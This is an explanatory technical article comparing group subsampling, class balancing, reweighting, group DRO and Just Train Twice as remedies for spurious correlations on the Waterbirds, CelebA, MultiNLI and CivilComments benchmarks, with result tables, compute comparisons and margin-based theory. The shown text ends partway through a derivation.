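# Group subsampling and class balancing as baselines against spurious correlations

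## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a label and an irrelevant property of the input that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. A classifier that relies on one can have high average accuracy and still get most cases wrong where the link doesn't hold. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed many special training methods to address this problem. Some of them have also found that a much simpler approach, balancing the training data and then training in the ordinary way, works nearly as well. A small dataset of bird pictures illustrates both the problem and the appeal of this approach.

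Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study classifiers that rely on the background instead of the object. They cut each bird out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted it onto a picture of water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background and 5% on the other. The set has 4,795 images, with 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

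Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and answers "landbird" whenever the background is land and "waterbird" whenever it is water. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the training images right, which is 95.0%. The other 240 images are the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, and it scores 0% on both groups. Anyone who checked only the overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the classifier could tell the two kinds of bird apart.

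### Definitions

The class $y$ is the label the classifier has to predict, here landbird or waterbird. The spurious attribute $a$, here the background, is a property of the input that correlates with the class in the training data but does not determine it. A core feature, such as the shape of the beak or feet, predicts the class whatever the background. A group $g = (y, a)$ is the set of all examples that share one combination of class and spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. In Waterbirds, the majority groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

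The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the output gets further from the true label $y_i$. The formula doesn't include the attribute, but sorting the sum by group gives a weighted average of the group losses, $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss over them. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land have 73% of the weight and waterbirds on land have 1.2%. Misclassifying every waterbird on land therefore lowers average accuracy by about one percentage point.

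Worst-group accuracy removes those weights. It is the test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{m_g} \sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

with $m_g$ the number of test examples in group $g$, and the bracket equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Some papers report the complement, worst-group error.) The background-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95% on the training mix and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Computing the measure requires someone to have labeled the attribute of every test example, although the classifier itself never sees those labels at test time.

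Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires enough test examples in the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues controlled how the Waterbirds images were made, so they could divide each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. The test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each; at the training proportions it would have had only about 68 waterbirds on land. With this equal split, a classifier that uses only the background would score exactly 50% on the raw test set. To keep the average comparable with training, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, which brings that classifier's average back to 95%. Average accuracies reported for Waterbirds are usually reweighted this way.

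### Three more datasets

Most of the experiments on balancing use Waterbirds together with three larger datasets whose makers had no such control.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to classify whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set, and blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 images. The test set has only 180 images of blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one ERM model's worst-group accuracy.

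MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences often used negation to write contradictions, so the spurious attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in that sentence. Three classes and two attribute values make six groups. The official test labels are not public, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the available data and split it again, with half for training and unusually large validation and test sets to measure accuracy on the rare groups.

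CivilComments contains comments posted under online articles, and the task is to flag the toxic ones. The version in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) records whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A classifier may treat these mentions as signs of toxicity and flag harmless comments, such as one that asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing. One comment can mention several identities, so the groups in *WILDS* overlap. Many papers instead use a single yes-or-no attribute for whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Combined with the toxicity label, this gives four separate groups, and the resulting worst-group scores are not interchangeable with those from the overlapping groups.

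The table gives the training counts, using the coarse version of CivilComments. The counts come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024). *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists the same numbers for the two image datasets.

| Dataset | Class | Training examples by attribute | | Class total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water | 3,682 |
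| | Waterbird | 56 on land | 1,057 on water | 1,113 |
| CelebA | Not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men | 138,503 |
| | Blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men | 24,267 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 57,498 without negation | 11,158 with negation | 68,656 |
| | Entailment | 67,376 without negation | 1,521 with negation | 68,897 |
| | Neutral | 66,630 without negation | 1,992 with negation | 68,622 |
| CivilComments | Not toxic | 148,186 without identity | 90,337 with identity | 238,523 |
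| | Toxic | 12,731 without identity | 17,784 with identity | 30,515 |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), the best-known paper on balancing, lists the right Waterbirds numbers under the wrong group names. Its table swaps the two kinds of bird and also the two backgrounds, so the 56 waterbirds on land appear there as landbirds on water. The original description by Sagawa and colleagues agrees with the assignment above.

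### How ordinary training fails

Real networks do better than the background-only classifier, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is still large. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, an early language model, on MultiNLI. Both models are small by current standards. With ERM and the usual settings, average and worst-group test accuracy were 97.3% and 60.0% on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. The worst-group accuracy on CelebA is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between its two classes.

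Average accuracy barely reflects this. When the same researchers stopped ERM training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. Average accuracy varied by less than four points across the three settings, while worst-group accuracy varied by more than fifty.

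These results also complicate the explanation based on group weights. In the standard runs, accuracy on the worst group's *training* examples was at least 99.9%. The networks were overparameterized, meaning large enough to fit every training example, and by the end of training they classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly. Once a group's loss is close to zero, it contributes almost nothing to the average loss, whatever its weight. The failure appears only on new images, so the problem can't simply be that ERM fails to fit the small groups during training. The networks fit those examples in some way that doesn't generalize to new images from the same groups.

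Plain ERM still has this problem. In 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that ERM had an average accuracy of 90.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 73.2% on Waterbirds, and 95.5% and 44.6% on CelebA. Both datasets also remain standard benchmarks. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses them along with CivilComments, and *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses them with vision-language models, which match images to text descriptions without training on the task.

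### Class imbalance and group imbalance

Most of the datasets in the table have both class imbalance and group imbalance, which makes the two easy to confuse. Class imbalance means that some labels are more common than others. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 in CelebA and 7.8 to 1 in CivilComments. Group imbalance means that some combinations of label and attribute are more common than others. The largest group outnumbers the smallest by 62 to 1 in Waterbirds, 52 to 1 in CelebA and 12 to 1 in CivilComments.

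A dataset with balanced classes can still have imbalanced groups. In MultiNLI, the three classes are the same size to within half a percent, but the largest group has 44 times as many examples as the smallest.

In all four datasets, groups of equal size imply classes of equal size, because every class has the same number of groups. But equal classes can still contain very unequal groups. In Waterbirds, if we discard landbirds at random until 1,113 are left, as many as there are waterbirds, about 1,057 of them will be on land and about 56 on water. The classes are now equal, but the background-only classifier still scores 95%, so balancing the classes has not weakened the correlation between bird and background.

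CelebA combines the two imbalances. Blond hair is about twelve times as common among women in the training set as among men (24.2% against 2.0%), so gender helps predict the label. But most of the women aren't blond either, so a classifier using only gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond". It would be right for 85.1% of the training images and wrong for every blond person. Blond men are rare even within the rare blond class. Similarly, in CivilComments, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 7.9% of the rest, and the best prediction from the attribute alone is still always "not toxic", with 88.7% accuracy.

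In MultiNLI, negation words are strongly correlated with contradiction but rare. Of the pairs with a negation word, 76.1% are contradictions, but only 7.1% of all pairs have one. The best classifier that uses only the presence of a negation word gets 38.1% accuracy on the training set, compared with 33.4% for always predicting the same class. A model that reaches 82.5% must therefore have learned much more than negation.

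Waterbirds is therefore the only one of the four in which the spurious attribute alone is nearly enough to solve the training task. The term "spurious correlation" covers rather different situations here, so there is no strong reason to expect one remedy to work equally well on all of them.

They share unequal group sizes, which are also what makes the attribute informative. If every combination of class and attribute were equally common, the attribute would not help predict the class, and the background-only classifier's accuracy would fall to 50%. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested the effect of group sizes on 3,000 artificial data points, with training that gave extra weight to the small groups. With 90% of the points in the majority groups, the worst-group error of very large models leveled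 off at around 55%, while the best small model reached 28.5%. When they made the groups equal in size, large models did better on the worst group than every small one. This is fairly direct evidence that imbalance can cause the failure, though in a setting where groups differ only in class and attribute. Real groups may also differ in difficulty or in the share of wrong labels, which equal group sizes would not fix.

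Youbi Idrissi and colleagues started from the counts in the table and suggested balancing the data first. This can mean discarding most of it. Equalizing the Waterbirds groups by removing images leaves 56 in each, or 224 out of 4,795, and deep networks usually get better with more data. It is therefore unclear how much removing the imbalance would help, even if imbalance causes the failure.

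## Balancing compared with group DRO and Just Train Twice

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared seven ways of training a classifier on the four datasets. Four balance the data by group or by class. The others are ERM and two methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy: group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) and Just Train Twice (JTT). All seven train the same networks but differ in which examples the network sees and how much each example counts.

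### Discarding, upsampling and loss upweighting

Group subsampling (SUBG) keeps all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the other groups. It does this once, before training, and then runs ordinary ERM on the smaller dataset. This leaves 224 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA (1,387 per group).

Class subsampling (SUBY) does the same with classes, so it doesn't need attribute labels. It usually discards much less data. In MultiNLI, where the classes are already almost equal in size, it removes only 309 sentence pairs. The counts below are calculated from the group sizes, using the coarse version of CivilComments.

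| Dataset | All training examples | SUBG keeps | SUBY keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 224 (4.7%) | 2,226 (46.4%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 5,548 (3.4%) | 48,534 (29.8%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 9,126 (4.4%) | 205,866 (99.9%) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 50,924 (18.9%) | 61,030 (22.7%) |

Group upsampling (RWG) keeps every example but changes how often each one appears. The sampler picks a group uniformly at random, then picks an example from that group, with replacement. An example from group $g$ has probability $\frac{1}{|G|\,n_g}$ of being drawn, where $|G|$ is the number of groups and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. In an epoch of 4,795 draws on Waterbirds, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while each landbird on land appears about once every three epochs. Class upsampling (RWY) picks a class instead of a group, so half of the images in a Waterbirds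 batch are waterbirds, but 95% of those are still on water.

Loss upweighting leaves both the data and the sampling alone and multiplies the loss of examples from small groups or classes. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, define the class version for two classes: the loss of every example in the smaller class counts $\gamma$ times, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the class sizes (3.31 for Waterbirds). For groups, we can set the weight to $w_g = \frac{n}{|G|\,n_g}$. The weighted average loss over the training set is then

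$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;=\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{|G|\,n_g}\,L_g(\theta) \;=\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g L_g(\theta)$$

This is also the expected loss of a single draw under RWG, so upsampling and loss upweighting, both called "reweighting", are equivalent in expectation. Their individual batches still differ considerably. An ordinary batch of 64 Waterbirds images contains less than one waterbird on land on average, and nearly half of such batches contain none. With loss upweighting, the smallest group therefore contributes rare, very large steps, while upsampling gives it many steps of ordinary size. SUBG also weights the groups equally, but it computes each $L_g$ from the few examples it keeps.

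Papers name these procedures inconsistently, as LaBonte and colleagues point out. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean only upsampling, which is the source of the abbreviations RWG and RWY. They did not test loss upweighting. LaBonte and Hill call subsampling "subsetting". In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues used "upweighting" for what is now called RWG. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check whether a procedure changes the data, the sampling or the loss.

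### Group DRO

ERM minimizes an average of the group losses weighted by group size, and balancing minimizes an average with equal weights. Group DRO minimizes the largest of them:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

On the right, $q$ is a set of non-negative group weights that add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The right-hand side is easier to optimize because the weights can change gradually during training.

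Sagawa and colleagues alternate between two updates. They multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows with its current loss and rescale the weights to add up to one. Then they take a gradient step on the network with those weights:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q \ell_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta\, \ell_g$$

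Here $\ell_g$ is the average loss of group $g$ in the current batch, $\eta_\theta$ is the usual learning rate and $\eta_q$ is the step size for the group weights. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, $\eta_q$ is 0.01, and one group has a loss of 2.0 while the others have 0.1. If these losses stayed constant, the hard group would have 69% of the weight after 100 steps and 99% after 300. In practice, its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weight then shifts to whichever group has the highest loss.

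If $\eta_q$ is zero, the weights stay equal and the objective is the same as for RWG, so comparing RWG with group DRO shows the effect of updating the weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO took less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training for the same number of epochs. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It also needs strong regularization, because once a network fits all of its training data, no high-loss group remains to shift weight towards.

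A version of group DRO with "group adjustments" adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, because small groups tend to lose more accuracy between training and test. In one Waterbirds run, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. With $C = 2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation set, the added term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on waterbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

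Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex, the group DRO solution always minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights, so the weights don't have to change during training to reach it. They also gave a counterexample for non-convex losses, and neural networks have non-convex losses. Even where suitable weights exist, they needn't be equal, so we can't predict from theory how well balancing will perform.

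In their own earlier experiments, with tuned settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for RWG and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively. RWG therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of group DRO's improvement over ERM on both image datasets. On MultiNLI it did not improve on ERM, scoring 64.8% compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

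### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method for cases where nobody has labeled the groups in the training data. In the first stage, they train a model with ERM for $T$ epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong, which they call the error set $E$. They stop early on purpose, since a large network would eventually classify everything correctly and leave $E$ empty. In the second stage, they build a new training set with $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of everything else, and train the final model on it with ERM. This amounts to minimizing

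$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, JTT is plain ERM. Its two extra hyperparameters, $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, need quite different values on different datasets. Liu and colleagues chose $T = 60$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$ for Waterbirds, $T = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$ for CelebA, and $T = 2$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 6$ for both text datasets. They picked these values using group labels in the validation set, so JTT avoids group labels only for the training examples.

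The early-stopped model in Just Train Twice is meant to rely on the spurious attribute, so that its mistakes come mostly from the minority groups. This only partly happened on Waterbirds. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set, which implies a total of about 260 images. Roughly half of the images were waterbirds on water, where the correlation holds, judging by the other rates that Liu and colleagues report. They attribute this to class imbalance, since the early model makes more mistakes on the rarer class.

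We calculate that the copying raises the share of waterbirds on water in the second model's training set from 22% to about 48%, landbirds on water from 4% to about 23%, and waterbirds on land from 1% to about 16%. The share of landbirds on land falls from 73% to about 13%. JTT therefore roughly balances the groups without group labels, though the resulting shares are still uneven.

Two checks by Liu and colleagues support this reading. When they swapped every image in the error set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds barely changed (86.0% instead of 86.7%). When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. The mix of groups seems to matter much more than the particular images. The early model's mistakes are less informative on MultiNLI, where the error set contains about 30% of the training data and the worst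 group is only 2.2 times as common in it as in the full dataset. Copying the error set therefore can't do much to balance the groups.

In its published results, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO across the four datasets. Liu and colleagues noted as a caveat that simply balancing the labels did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, but they didn't pursue this further.

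Both methods are still in use as baselines, for example in *AIA$^{2}$* (2026), which proposes a new way to improve accuracy on small groups.

### The comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues first released their comparison in 2021. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and a pretrained BERT on the two text datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch size, and ran each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 7,000 training runs. They trained for up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets, then picked the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This selection used group labels for every method, including ERM.

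The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| RWY | No | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
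| SUBY | No | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| RWG | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| SUBG | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average, 1.7 points ahead of SUBG. But that lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it is ahead by 9.1 points. On the other three datasets it is 1.3 points ahead on CelebA, 2.0 behind on Waterbirds and 1.9 behind on CivilComments. Over those three, SUBG averages 82.2 and group DRO 81.3, so SUBG leads by about 0.9 points after discarding between 81% and 97% of the training data. A difference this small is well within the noise, and I would read it as a tie. (The standard deviation for group DRO on Waterbirds alone is 3.4 points.)

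RWY beats JTT by 2.1 points on average, and neither uses group labels in training. Nearly all of that gap comes from CelebA, where JTT's score has a standard deviation of 7.7 points. On the other three datasets, RWY averages 73.9 and JTT 73.6. RWY is simpler and no worse, but these numbers don't show that it is better.

JTT's hyperparameters were also harder to search. For the image datasets, there are 105 possible combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, so 50 random tries cover up to half of them. JTT's two extra hyperparameters raise the number to 1,890, and 50 tries cover less than 3%. Needing a bigger search makes JTT worse for most users, but it also means that JTT may be able to score higher than it did here. Liu and colleagues had reported 81.1% for JTT on CelebA, 5.5 points higher than its score in the table.

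Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran group DRO without group adjustments, one of its refinements. They fixed $\eta_q$ at 0.1, and their list of tuned settings doesn't include the adjustment constant $C$. With group adjustments, Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, both above SUBG's scores in the table. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that group DRO would have won with the adjustments, but the claim of a tie applies only to group DRO without them.

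### How much of the table is noise

SUBY and RWY are practically the same procedure as ERM on MultiNLI, where SUBY removes only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Yet SUBY scored 64.9%, ERM 67.6% and RWY 68.0%. The random search and random seeds alone can therefore produce differences of about three points, which are larger than most of the gaps between the better methods.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran a significance test separately for the methods with and without group labels. They conclude that the methods within each set perform similarly, apart from group DRO on MultiNLI and SUBY on CivilComments. This seems to overstate the similarity on CivilComments, where ERM is also more than six points behind both RWY and JTT, with standard deviations of two points or less. The test checks whether all the averages in a set could be equal, so a positive result doesn't show which method is responsible.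 With five runs per method, failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none.

SUBY scored 51.2% on CivilComments, ten points below ERM and twenty below SUBG, and gaps that large can't be noise. SUBY keeps 61,030 comments and SUBG only 50,924, so the amount of data can't explain SUBY's failure, and which comments each method keeps must matter. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues advise against using SUBY at all, but their table doesn't support advice that strong, because SUBY did as well as ERM on CelebA.

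The table does not show how much RWY's performance depends on its settings. On CivilComments, its five best combinations of settings had worst-group accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3%. The five best ranged from 70.2% to 71.8% for SUBG and from 68.0% to 69.9% for group DRO. Someone with a smaller tuning budget could easily end up with a much worse RWY model than the one in the table.

### Why group DRO wins on MultiNLI

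Youbi Idrissi and colleagues attribute the MultiNLI exception to the dataset. Negation words help with only a small share of the sentence pairs, so there isn't much to gain from removing their correlation with contradiction. Balancing removes it but leaves the model with less training data. SUBG discards most of the data, and they argue that RWG has a similar effect when training stops after a few epochs, because by then it has drawn only some of the majority examples. Group DRO can shift the weights more gently. They illustrate this with a single sentence pair, which they describe as cherry-picked, that group DRO got right and the other two methods got wrong.

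The part about lost data is possible to check with a formula from the same paper. If a group has $N$ examples and we draw from it $k$ times with replacement, the expected number of different examples is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

The best RWG model on MultiNLI stopped after two epochs, or about 68,700 draws per group. By then it had trained on roughly 64% of the largest group and practically all of the small ones, about 141,000 different pairs in total. SUBG trained on only 9,126 pairs, a fifteenth as many, and scored 0.7 points lower. The search allowed up to seven epochs, enough for RWG to train on 97% of the largest group, but validation scores were still best at two. So missing data can't be what limits RWG on MultiNLI, although it may well limit SUBG.

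(The paper's own example of this effect has a slip. It gives the share of CelebA's majority examples that RWG has seen after three epochs as 44%. The formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three, and the best CelebA run in the paper's appendix stopped after about six.)

I think a better explanation is that group size is a poor predictor of difficulty on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues reported ERM's test accuracy for each group. Accuracy is lowest, at 67.9%, on neutral pairs with negation, which are a small group. But the second lowest accuracy, 77.0%, is on contradictions without negation, which make up 28% of the training data. The highest, 94.5%, is on contradictions with negation, which make up only 5%. Balancing gives each of the six groups a weight of 16.7%, so it triples the weight of the easiest group and cuts that of the second hardest by 40%.

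In Waterbirds and CelebA, by contrast, the smallest groups are also the hardest, so equal weights shift training toward the hardest groups. Group DRO weights groups by loss rather than size, so it can adapt to either situation. This would also explain why RWG failed on MultiNLI in the 2019 experiments, where Sagawa and colleagues suspected that it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. This explanation is still an inference from published numbers. It could be tested directly by training with fixed weights copied from a finished group DRO run and checking whether the advantage remains.

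Under both explanations, balancing by size should do worse than group DRO when the attribute is a weak shortcut and some of the large groups are hard. Neither explanation gives a reason to think that MultiNLI is unusual among real datasets, and one exception in only four datasets is a large share.

### More groups

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tested the same seven methods on new data, using code adapted from the original comparison. They applied style transfer, which redraws one image in the visual style of another, to photographs of plants, animals, vehicles and other subjects. The class is the label and the style is the spurious attribute. Up to 12 classes and 12 styles make as many as 144 groups, instead of four or six. Each class has a typical style, and for the training set they kept all of the class's images in that style but only 5% to 20% of its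 images in each of the other styles.

They found that simple balancing remained competitive, but that the ranking of the methods changed as the number of groups grew. Adding classes and styles also reduced the bias by itself, which helped the other methods. Their design helps explain why. If each class keeps only 5% of the images in its untypical styles, then with two classes and two styles, about 5% of the training images break the correlation, as in Waterbirds. With 12 of each, every class has 11 untypical styles, which together make up about 35% of the images. SUBG also keeps more of the data, about 39% compared with 10%. (These figures ignore some extra class imbalance that Mussard and colleagues added.) Adding groups therefore does more than make the problem harder, and the ties in the 2021 table may not hold when there are many groups.

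### Training costs

The other argument for balancing is that training is faster. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured the average time per epoch across the datasets as 5 minutes for SUBG, 19 for SUBY, 33 for RWG, 39 for ERM, RWY and group DRO, and 74 for JTT, so they describe subsampling as seven times faster than group DRO.

However, an epoch is one pass through the training set, and SUBG's training set is smaller, so its epochs are shorter and it may need more of them. The paper's appendix lists the epoch at which each method's best model stopped, averaged over the five runs. Multiplying this by the number of examples per epoch gives the number of examples each method had processed by that point.

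| Dataset | SUBG | Group DRO | Group DRO relative to SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 8.2 × 5,548 ≈ 45,000 | 15.4 × 162,770 ≈ 2,507,000 | 55 times as many |
| MultiNLI | 5.6 × 9,126 ≈ 51,000 | 5.4 × 206,175 ≈ 1,113,000 | 22 times as many |
| CivilComments | 3.2 × 50,924 ≈ 163,000 | 4.2 × 269,038 ≈ 1,130,000 | 7 times as many |
| Waterbirds | 175.2 × 224 ≈ 39,000 | 6.0 × 4,795 ≈ 29,000 | 0.7 times as many |

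On CelebA, SUBG saves far more computation than one would estimate from the time per epoch. On Waterbirds it saves none, because it needed 175 passes through its 224 images and processed about a third more examples than group DRO. RWG processed the fewest of the three on Waterbirds, about 14,000.

Training time also depends on batch size, not only on the number of examples. The best SUBG model on CelebA used batches of 8 and the best group DRO model used batches of 64, so the ratio is 55 when measured in examples but about 7 in gradient steps. Small batches use graphics processors less efficiently, so the saving in time is probably between those two figures.

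The best epoch isn't known in advance. On Waterbirds, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained every model for the full 360 epochs and picked the best epoch afterwards. At that length, SUBG processes about 81,000 examples per run and group DRO about 1.7 million. Searching for good settings therefore takes much less compute with SUBG on all four datasets, even though the winning run on Waterbirds doesn't. For most users, the search uses more compute than the winning run.

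The claim that RWG is 1.2 times faster than group DRO is harder to defend. Both go through the whole dataset each epoch, and group DRO adds very little computation. ERM took as long per epoch as group DRO. The six-minute difference probably comes from different batch sizes or machines.

Balancing does not need JTT's additional hyperparameters, $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, but this advantage matters less in the comparison with group DRO. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues count five tuned hyperparameters for group DRO and four for balancing, but they kept $\eta_q$ fixed, so they searched over the same four for both methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists easy tuning among group DRO's advantages. It compares group DRO with a less compute-intensive use of balanced data, which freezes a trained network and refits only the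 last layer. Group DRO generally improved the models more, but it took longer to converge and would still have needed more compute without the initial ERM training.

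## Why discarding examples lasts when reweighting them fades

With tuned settings, RWG and SUBG came within half a point of each other in the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. When training runs longer or with less regularization, SUBG keeps almost all of its accuracy, while RWG loses about half of its lead over ERM. This difference comes from what happens after a model has fitted every training example.

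### How a weight moves the boundary

Take a linear classifier with output $\theta \cdot x$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$. The margin of an example is $m_i = y_i\,(\theta \cdot x_i)$, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ once the margin is large. If the example has a weight $w$, then

$$w \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) \;\approx\; w\,e^{-m} \;=\; e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

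so the weight has the same effect as subtracting $\log w$ from the margin. A weight of 100 subtracts only 4.6. Training compensates by giving that example a margin about 4.6 larger than that of an unweighted one.

How much a shift of 4.6 matters depends on the size of the parameters. If the data are linearly separable, some $\theta$ classifies every training example correctly, and doubling it doubles all the margins and lowers the loss without moving the boundary. Without regularization, the parameters therefore keep growing, and a fixed shift of 4.6 matters less and less.

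Here is a small example with one input $x$ and output $\theta x + b$. One class has a single example at $-1$, and the other has examples at 1 and 2. Ordinary training moves the boundary towards 0, halfway between the two nearest examples. If we give the example at $-1$ a weight of 100, gradient descent puts the boundary at about $\frac{\log 100}{2\theta} = \frac{2.3}{\theta}$, which is 0.46 when $\theta$ is 5 but only 0.05 when $\theta$ is 50. If we discard the example at 1 instead, the boundary tends to 0.5, halfway between $-1$ and 2, and further training doesn't move it back to 0.

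The general result comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They proved that on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss behaves as

$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \|\theta\|^2 \;\text{ such that }\; y_i\,(\theta \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

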